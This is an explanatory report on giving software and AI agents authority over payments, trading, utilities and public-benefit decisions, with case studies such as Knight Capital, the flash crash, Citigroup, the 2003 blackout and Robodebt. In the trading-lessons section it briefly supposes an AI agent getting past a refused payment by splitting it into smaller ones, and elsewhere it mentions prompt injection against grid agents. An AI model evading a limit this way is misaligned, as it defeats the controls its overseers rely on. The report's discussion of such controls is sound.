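The researchers then had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online form with further scenarios. One described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. The agent completed the form by itself and tended to ask for human help with suspicious cases like this one.

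These results make a reasonable case for further trials, but they do not show that an agent could safely run a live payment desk. No money moved, the researchers wrote each scenario as a well-defined problem with the relevant facts supplied, and no other banks reacted to the agent's choices. Aldasoro and Desai warn that agents may do badly in unprecedented events, such as a severe cash shortage, and recommend keeping a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions. In the journal version, they ask more modestly whether models can "assist with" such tasks.

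### How far have banks and supervisors gone?

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator, 75% of financial firms were already using AI. Of the reported uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous, according to Gong. The figures predate most payment agents. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* notes that the two authorities are now working on an update.

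British banks were testing agents by late 2025, and the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, expected early consumer products to arrive in 2026. She told Reuters that the new risks came mainly from "the ability for something to be done at pace", according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). At the time, the FCA planned to rely on existing rules that hold senior managers responsible and require firms to put customers' interests first.

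The FCA's position changed over the following year. In March 2026 it said it would consider whether agents' payments needed new regulation (Payment Expert, *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments*, 2026). In July it published the Mills Review, which recommended a trusted framework for agents in finance, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. By October the FCA planned to develop such a framework, covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

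FCA guidance followed in November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms remain responsible for their AI systems even if a supplier built them. They also need to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and find out what it is allowed to do. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent provides payment services or financial advice.

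Other authorities have mostly used broader rules. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, while US agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have relied on existing powers and voluntary guidance, according to Aldasoro and Desai.

International bodies have focused more on the risks of many firms using similar systems. Gong notes that the BIS, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board (which monitors risks to the global financial system) have all warned about AI models that behave alike and firms that depend on the same few suppliers. He argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how much they differ and how directly their decisions lead to transactions.

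The cash-management experiment suggests how this might happen. Suppose 20 banks use the same model, and a news report makes urgent payments seem likely. Each agent holds back its small payments to save cash, so no bank receives the money it expected from the others. With less cash coming in, the agents hold back more payments.

Human cash managers can cause the same problem, since they already delay payments when they are worried. But 20 managers would probably differ in how worried they were, while copies of one model might all reach the same conclusion within seconds. Each agent could stay within its own bank's limits, so a supervisor would have to compare activity across the banks to notice the problem.

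## What did automated trading teach about failures at machine speed?

Stock and futures markets gave software authority to act long before anyone gave a language model access to a bank account, and the failures described here all involved conventional trading software. In the best-known case, the trading firm had set a limit that its software probably exceeded within seconds, but the limit was not connected to the program sending the orders.

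### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that nobody had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the causes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in a router, a program that broke large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders without end if anything switched it on.

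In July 2012 Knight added code to handle small investors' orders under a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that "yes" would start the new function instead. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the missing copy.

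When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. The defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

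People had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, presumably because they suspected it had caused the problem. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

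Knight's senior staff could see a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

### What would a faster stop have saved?

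A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. If the losses had built up steadily, stopping after one minute would have saved about $450 million, and stopping after five minutes about $409 million. The first minute may have cost less than the average, because the attempted repair later spread the fault.

The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion and grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at that level might also have interrupted trading on ordinary days, since the account held several kinds of position. But even an automatic stop at $200 million would have halted the router after about 80 seconds, at a cost of roughly $14 million.

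Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Its rival Getco helped rescue the company and later merged with it.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The company changed that system but, the SEC found, did not broadly consider whether others could also send bad orders.

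### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's loss began with a single defective program. In the flash crash two years earlier, programs that appear to have followed their rules helped cause a collapse that none of their owners had planned.

The main events took place in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, combines trading records with the official account by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with the market already volatile, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

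That rule made the program sell faster when other traders traded more. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be to sell 2,700. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth and pushed the volume up to 60,000, the target would double to 5,400, even if no new long-term buyer had appeared.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much, seem to have absorbed the first wave of selling. Then they began selling too, and the extra volume seems to have made the fund's program sell faster, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. For about a minute and a half, the fast traders apparently passed contracts mostly among themselves.

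Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's order to sell 75,000. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders waiting for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. Researchers still disagree about how aggressively the fund's program sold.

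At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is triggered when a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, would push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. The exchange then holds an auction to set a new starting price. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

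CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery began before the program stopped.

The pause applied only to futures, and trouble continued in individual shares. According to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, many trading firms' own systems had paused in reaction to the falling prices, and some firms withdrew altogether. Each firm was protecting itself, but their combined actions left few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% higher or lower than at 2:40. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

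Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 573 points in five minutes. At its lowest, it was 9.16% below the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide trading halt under the rules at the time.

### How do the controls work?

Regulators and exchanges now use several layers of control. All of them can take effect without anyone judging the individual order.

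| Control | Who holds it | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker or trading firm | An order that exceeds a set price, size or capital limit, or looks like a duplicate | Software rejects the order |
| Kill function | The trading firm, with a separate one at the exchange | One decision to withdraw orders | Cancels all waiting orders, or a chosen group |
| Price band or price-speed limit | The exchange | A price that moves too far or too fast | Pauses trading in that share or contract |
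| Market-wide halt | The exchanges together | A fall in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% or 20% | Stops trading across the US share market |

The US market-access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have pre-trade controls that reject orders above its pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also catch orders with an unreasonable price or size, including a burst of them over a short period. They must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit. The broker's chief executive must certify the system every year.

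The SEC adopted this rule in November 2010, so it already applied to Knight in August 2012. Even with the rule in force and a certification signed by its chief executive that March, Knight had not connected its limits to its router. The company paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Compliance is still uneven. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, lists common failings. Some firms set thresholds too high for their business or exempt certain types of order, and others rely on a supplier's controls without understanding them. FINRA also tells firms to make sure that temporary increases in limits end.

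The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires trading firms to have a kill function, a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A firm must also know which program, trader or client sent each order, so that it can cancel a faulty program's orders and leave the rest. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, although the firm doesn't need a single button to do it.

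Exchanges have their own kill function under a companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*. They can use it when duplicate orders appear by mistake, or when a firm cannot delete its own orders and asks for help. Neither the exchange's kill function nor the firm's can undo a completed trade. At Knight, orders were turning into trades at an average of about 1,500 a second, so cancelling the waiting orders would have achieved little unless someone also switched off the router.

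Exchanges can stop trading even when every firm believes its own program is working. After the flash crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to limit how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. CME later added Velocity Logic, a control that pauses trading in a contract when its price moves too far too fast. It was triggered several times on 9 April 2025 after news of a pause in US tariffs, according to Interactive Brokers.

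Market-wide trading halts, which normally last 15 minutes, were triggered in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group reviewed them and concluded that they seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. But automatic halts can also interrupt a recovery. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* reports that 60% of the pauses in individual securities during the turmoil of 24 August 2015 came while prices were rising from their lows.

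### Warnings and fixed limits at Citigroup

In 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker made a mistake in an order, and the bank's software then carried it out, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The accident allows an unusually direct comparison between asking a person to confirm an order and enforcing a limit.

On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong box, which created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

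Some of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these had already stopped $248 billion. Further controls blocked or suspended about $170 billion more. The trading program was designed to spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake and cancel the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the original order. European share prices fell briefly, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

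The fixed limits therefore stopped far more of the order than either approval step, but they did not stop all of it. The London desk had no hard block on the total size of a basket of shares, while its New York counterpart had had one since 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, found that such a block would have stopped the whole order. People monitoring the trades did little better than the pop-ups. One team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

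### What carries over to language-model agents?

The most useful lesson for AI agents is that each limit needs a mechanism that stops the agent when it reaches the limit. Relying on a spending cap that only changes a number on a dashboard would repeat Knight's mistake.

A cap on each payment would not stop a run of £940 invoices, and a cap on each trading order has the same weakness. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says firms should check parent orders as well as the child orders they produce, partly to catch a program stuck in a loop. It also says traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. An AI agent that looks for a way round a refused payment might split it in the same way.

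ESMA counts software as algorithmic trading if it sets the price, timing or size of an order, even when a trader must authorise the order before it goes out. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity does not count. Under that test, the invoice agent that drafts payments for a clerk would need much the same controls as the one that releases them.

EU rules also require a designated person to authorise a trading program before a firm puts it into use or substantially updates it. ESMA recommends that firms consider new tests when they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside supplier. A company that rents a language model would likewise have to decide whether to test again whenever its supplier changed the model.

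Other parts of the trading system are harder to apply to AI agents. Trading orders have standard fields for what to trade, whether to buy or sell, how much and at what price, so software can multiply the amount by the price and check the result against a limit in a fraction of a second. An AI agent may send an email, edit a database or change a supplier's bank details, and many of these actions have no obvious price. Changing the bank details costs nothing at the time, but it could send the next year's payments to a thief.

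Software can also recognise two identical orders more easily than two emails that make the same promise in different words. Share trades pass through an exchange that can monitor orders from many firms and pause them all, but no equivalent institution watches the whole sequence when an agent writes to customers, updates records and pays through three networks.

Stopping an AI agent may also be less safe than pausing trading. A five-second pause in futures trading lets buyers return, but an agent stopped halfway through a job could leave a company uninsured if it had cancelled the old policy before buying the new one. Even in trading, a sudden withdrawal of orders can disturb the market, so ESMA wants gradual procedures around the kill function.

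Before a firm uses a trading program, EU rules require it to cap how many orders the program can send, how many products it can trade and how many exchanges it can use. A company could similarly cap how many emails an AI agent sends, how many records it changes and how many systems it can reach. These counts are crude measures of harm, though. A limit of 50 emails an hour would stop an agent from flooding customers, but it would let through a single email that accepted a ruinous contract.

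## How far can AI agents operate power grids, water and other utilities?

Utilities let machines act without approval long before stock exchanges did, because parts of a power grid cannot run any other way. Language-model agents have a much smaller role so far. Operators and researchers describe using them to check maintenance requests, answer questions and propose repairs to simulated networks. None of these accounts describes a language model controlling live pumps, valves or switches.

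### What already acts on its own

Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves, turbines and switches. The fastest of them on a power grid are protection devices such as relays, which measure the current on a line and open a circuit breaker when it passes a set level. If a tree falls on the line, the relay and breaker typically disconnect it in about a tenth of a second, before the heat can wreck equipment.

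Control software works more slowly, adjusting the output of power stations every few seconds to match demand, or starting a pump when a water tank runs low. Human operators plan further ahead, deciding for example which power lines they can shut down for repair next week, and they intervene when something goes wrong.

Engineers can specify and test most of this automation. If a relay should trip at 600 amps, a technician can feed it 590 and then 610, check that only the higher current opens the breaker, and expect the same result next year. But a language model may respond differently to the same alarm a second time, because developers usually build some randomness into its output. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total,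 warns of this variation.

The guidance sorts a utility's computers into levels and gives examples of how AI might be used at each:

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory software for one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
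| 3 | Supervisory software for a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that help with office work and data analysis |

Machine learning therefore already runs close to the equipment, but mostly as small models that each make one kind of prediction. Language models typically run at the top two levels, where they may work on data copied out of the control network.

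### From advice to control in Google's data centres

A data centre's cooling plant is also operational technology. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators checked and applied them. By August 2018 a new version was controlling the cooling directly at several sites, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). This version used neural networks to predict energy use and had no language model.

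The operators prompted the change. They had learned useful things from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The 2018 system chose new settings every five minutes, which would be tedious to do by hand.

Every five minutes, the AI system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence. It then checked the best remaining actions against safety limits the operators had written and sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits. If the AI sent a setting of 4°C for the cooling water and the local minimum was 6°C, the local system would reject it, however large the predicted energy saving.

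Software also monitored the plant continuously and moved it to a neutral state if the AI broke a safety limit. The handover was gradual to avoid sudden changes. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the older rule-based automation would take over.

Google reported a 12% improvement in cooling efficiency when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. These figures compare the energy used per unit of cooling with the plant's own past performance, and do not measure the electricity use of the whole data centre. Google had also kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

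This was an unusually favourable place to hand over control because operators could write the limits as numbers, an older system was ready to take over, and a mistake would mainly have harmed Google's own servers. A power grid also has numerical limits, but it has no neutral state that keeps a city's lights on whatever goes wrong.

### What language-model agents do on the grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, has one of the clearest public examples of agents in daily use. Companies that want to take a power line or generator out of service for maintenance must first send CAISO a request. Someone has to check these requests together, because two outages that are harmless separately may overload the remaining lines on the same day.

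In 2025 CAISO, California's grid operator, planned a pilot in which a language model would check requests for anomalies and recommend next steps. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, promised that operators would make the final decisions. The tool, called Genie, is now in production and people still make the decisions, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 industry panel. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built Genie. One agent writes a nightly report on the next day's requests, another answers questions about procedures, and a third monitors critical outages and alerts staff.

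CAISO also oversees reliability for much of the western United States, where companies send in more than 700 outage requests a day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or roughly three and a half minutes each. Genie analyses more than 500 in under eight minutes, or about one a second.

Khuhro gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge those analyses. Asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparing the model's results with those of conventional methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. As with Maven, much depends on how the organisation uses the time it saves, because people can catch a missed problem only if they still look at the requests that Genie did not flag.

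Most AI tools in the energy sector have focused on forecasting, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Poor records may be holding back wider use. Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why. The US Department of Energy is nevertheless funding tools to support grid operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

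### Repairing a simulated grid

Researchers have given agents more freedom in simulations. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built an agent to repair faults such as overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. It could adjust generators, switch lines or reduce customers' supply, then rerun the simulation to check whether the fault was fixed.

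The agent fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of limit violations from 497 to 237. It did worse on larger networks, and real transmission grids can have thousands of buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect). It repaired 8 of 13 cases on the network with 14 buses but only 3 of 13 on the one with 57.

These results probably understate what agents can do now, because the agent used GPT-4o, an old model, and hit a cap on the number of steps on larger networks. On the other hand, a repair counted as complete if no violations remained, even if the agent had cut off some customers to achieve this, and a grid operator would want to know who lost power.

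The same paper tested newer models on power-flow analysis, which calculates how much electricity each line carries. The models worked with and without a solver, a conventional program that solves the equations. Without one, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were wrong by an average of 54 to 99 megawatts per line on a 118-bus network. With one, the average error was below 0.003 megawatts. Stronger models have come out since, but utilities already have solvers, so they have little reason to let a language model do the calculation. Rojas and colleagues recommend that the model choose the tools and explain the answer, while the solver calculates it and a separate check determines whether to report it.

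Most other grid agents also call conventional software. *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025) reports consistently correct solutions on standard test networks. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a different system, which studies requests to connect to the grid. Its agent chose the right tool in 84% of cases across 50 simulated scenarios. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested an assistant on a detailed simulation of the Greek transmission grid. The assistant needed operator approval for any action with side effects, and it completed 93.7% of its tasks.

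That last figure means roughly one failure in sixteen tasks. An engineer could use such an assistant if the failures were easy to spot, but that rate would be intolerable in software that switched live lines. *Grid-Agent* (2025) does plan changes to a simulated network's switches and batteries, but it describes itself as an exploration, not a finished product. Rojas and colleagues still list real-time control and the coordination of protection devices as open problems.

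### Who should move the pumps?

Water networks raise the same question of how to divide the work. Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WaterAdmin* that language models should not control pumps and valves directly, because a model may choose physically impossible settings, settle for a poor solution or take too long to reply.

One water-control system uses a language model only to predict demand. If a stadium has a match tonight, for example, the model reads the event notice and estimates how much water the area will need. A separate machine-learning program, trained on a simulator, uses that estimate to set pump speeds and valve positions.

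The researchers tested the system on a simulated network with 92 points of demand and measured pressure at 13 representative points. They counted pressure below 20 or above 100 pounds per square inch as a violation.

| Controller | Pressure too high | Pressure too low | Energy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's built-in rules | 93.5% | 3.1% | 30.0 MWh |
| Machine learning alone | 19.6% | 17.7% | 3.0 MWh |
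| Machine learning with six-hour language-model forecasts | 7.6% | 15.0% | 0.9 MWh |

The language model's forecasts helped, and the energy savings look enormous, but the built-in rules are a weak comparison because they kept the pressure far too high almost all the time. The rules were much better, though, at preventing low pressure, which can let contaminated groundwater into leaky pipes and leave firefighters short of water. With two-hour or four-hour forecasts, low pressure was more common than with machine learning alone.

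No real utility could accept these violation rates. The experiment supports using a language model to read event notices, but the program that controls the pumps would need much more work before anyone connected it to a town's water supply.

### What governments advise

The December 2025 guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property.

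CISA and its partners advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, though they do not rule out every form of AI control. They also advise care with any system that directly influences a process, since problems can grow before operators notice. Utilities should decide in advance when to switch back to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control requires staff who can still run the plant by hand, so the agencies also warn about operators losing those skills.

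The guidance prefers arrangements that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way in. An agent that works on a copy of that data cannot stop a pump, even after a prompt injection, though it can still give bad advice about one. This limits the agent in the same way that a read-only credential limits the invoice agent.

It is less clear what counts as a safety decision. An agent that opens a relief valve has clearly made one, but an agent whose formal task is only to sort alarms could hurt someone just as badly if it ranks a gas leak near the bottom of a list of 200 and delays the response.

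Later guidance on agents is stricter about access, though it mainly concerns office computing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published with partner agencies in May, recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and using them only for low-risk tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it also advises organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

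The December guidance is explicitly voluntary. The Idaho National Laboratory paper *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector. The EU has gone further. As Mylonas and colleagues point out, the AI Act's rules on human oversight also cover safety components in electricity supply.

Stewart and colleagues propose matching the controls on AI to the consequences of failure. A utility could largely automate customers' energy reports, while AI that operated protection devices might need a conventional fallback and conditions for manual control. They also argue against avoiding AI altogether, since the shifting demand from data centres and other customers is becoming too complex for people to process unaided.

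### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Keeping a person in charge helps little if that person cannot see what is happening. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The joint US-Canadian investigation traced its start to Ohio, where the alarm software at a utility called FirstEnergy stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. Nothing on the operators' screens showed the failure, and they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

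Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees, and relays disconnected them as designed. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies rang to report trouble, but the operators' system showed none. Technicians restarted a failed server at about 3:08 without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again.

At about 4:06, a relay disconnected another line that had no fault, because the line's heavy current and low voltage met the relay's conditions for one. The collapse then spread across the region in about seven minutes. Investigators concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have prevented it. The region eventually lost roughly 61,800 megawatts. The operators had the authority to intervene, and nearly an hour to do so after the first of these lines failed,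 but they did not know that they needed to.

Too many alarms can also hide a problem. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from a US energy laboratory, describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. The laboratory's prototype assistant, eGridGPT, is meant to help operators interpret such data. In 2003 a similar assistant might have flagged that the neighbours' phone calls contradicted the screens, which showed no alarms.

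But an assistant that summarises alarms can also fail silently. If it omits a critical alarm, the operator's screen looks normal, as it did for FirstEnergy's staff. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it.

A control room can reduce this risk by keeping the original alarms on a separate screen and sending a harmless test alarm through the system every five minutes. If the test alarm fails to appear, a separate circuit sounds a buzzer. At FirstEnergy, this test would probably have exposed the fault by 2:20, about 45 minutes before the first of the three lines touched a tree.

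## When may a public agency let software decide about a person?

In the European Union, a public agency can usually let software alone make an important decision about someone only if a law authorises it and protects that person's rights. The rule covers any automated processing, from a simple formula to an AI agent.

A benefits office approves claims, cuts payments and demands money back. A tax authority sends a bill or withholds a refund, a licensing office turns down a taxi driver, and a police force puts a name on a list of people to stop. These are all operational actions, even if the software only changes a record. Because changing a record is enough, an agency can hand these actions over to software far more easily than a utility can hand over control of its pumps.

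### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, generally protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract with the person requires them, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them and sets suitable safeguards. Public agencies will mostly need such a law, because someone who depends on a benefit cannot freely refuse consent. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes that a law might authorise. A separate EU directive covers police work against crime.

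The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked what data the agency held, it gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

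The court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that when a bank relies so strongly on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score had been worked out. The judges also read Article 22 as a general ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

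SCHUFA's credit score was only advisory, but it legally counted as the decision. An agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an official give final approval.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. Suppose a benefits office scores claims for fraud and its officials decide whether to suspend payment. If they suspend 97 of every 100 high-scoring claims, the score looks like a decision. If they phone the claimants first and suspend 40, it probably isn't one. The court gave no percentage, and a high rate of agreement could mean either that officials never check or that the software is nearly always right. To tell which, the office would need records of what its officials looked at before they agreed.

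The argument about explanations is also weaker when an office calculates its own scores, because the office has the information that the bank lacked. The argument is strongest when the office buys scores from a supplier that keeps its method secret.

A law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. These rules could still change under a proposal to amend the GDPR. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), dated 15 April, is a draft from negotiations over that proposal.

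### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

One of the best-documented failures of automated decision-making in government involved no AI. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed benefit overpayments. A royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces much of the inquiry's overview.

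Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had income figures from employers, often covering a whole year. Robodebt compared those figures with the income people had declared to the benefits agency. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and treated the average as the person's income.

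In an invented example, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims no benefit. Her job then ends, and for the remaining 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
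|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

The software calculates that she owes A$5,200, and a 10% penalty brings the demand to A$5,720. She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Students were particularly exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't line up, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who analysed the method for the inquiry.

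Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only prompted an official to look at the file. Officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking employers for details. Robodebt's designers wanted to handle most cases online with as few staff as possible, and the predicted savings depended on it. They deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the cases officials had previously reviewed in a year.

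The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from officials to recipients, who now had to show that they had not been overpaid. This sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told recipients to keep them for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business.

Many people never replied, perhaps because they had moved house or did not understand the letter. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% made contact. The software treated silence as grounds to go ahead. Replying could also backfire, because some people logged on and correctly confirmed their annual earnings without any warning that the software would spread the money over the whole year. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

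*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. According to the royal commission, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports about A$112 million in compensation paid in 2022 and another A$475 million that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Refunds and compensation total about A$1.33 billion. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

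### Who was at fault?

The software did the calculation its designers had specified. A far more advanced system given the same instruction would also have divided A$26,000 by 26. People made the errors that mattered when they chose the rule and kept using it after several warnings.

In late 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

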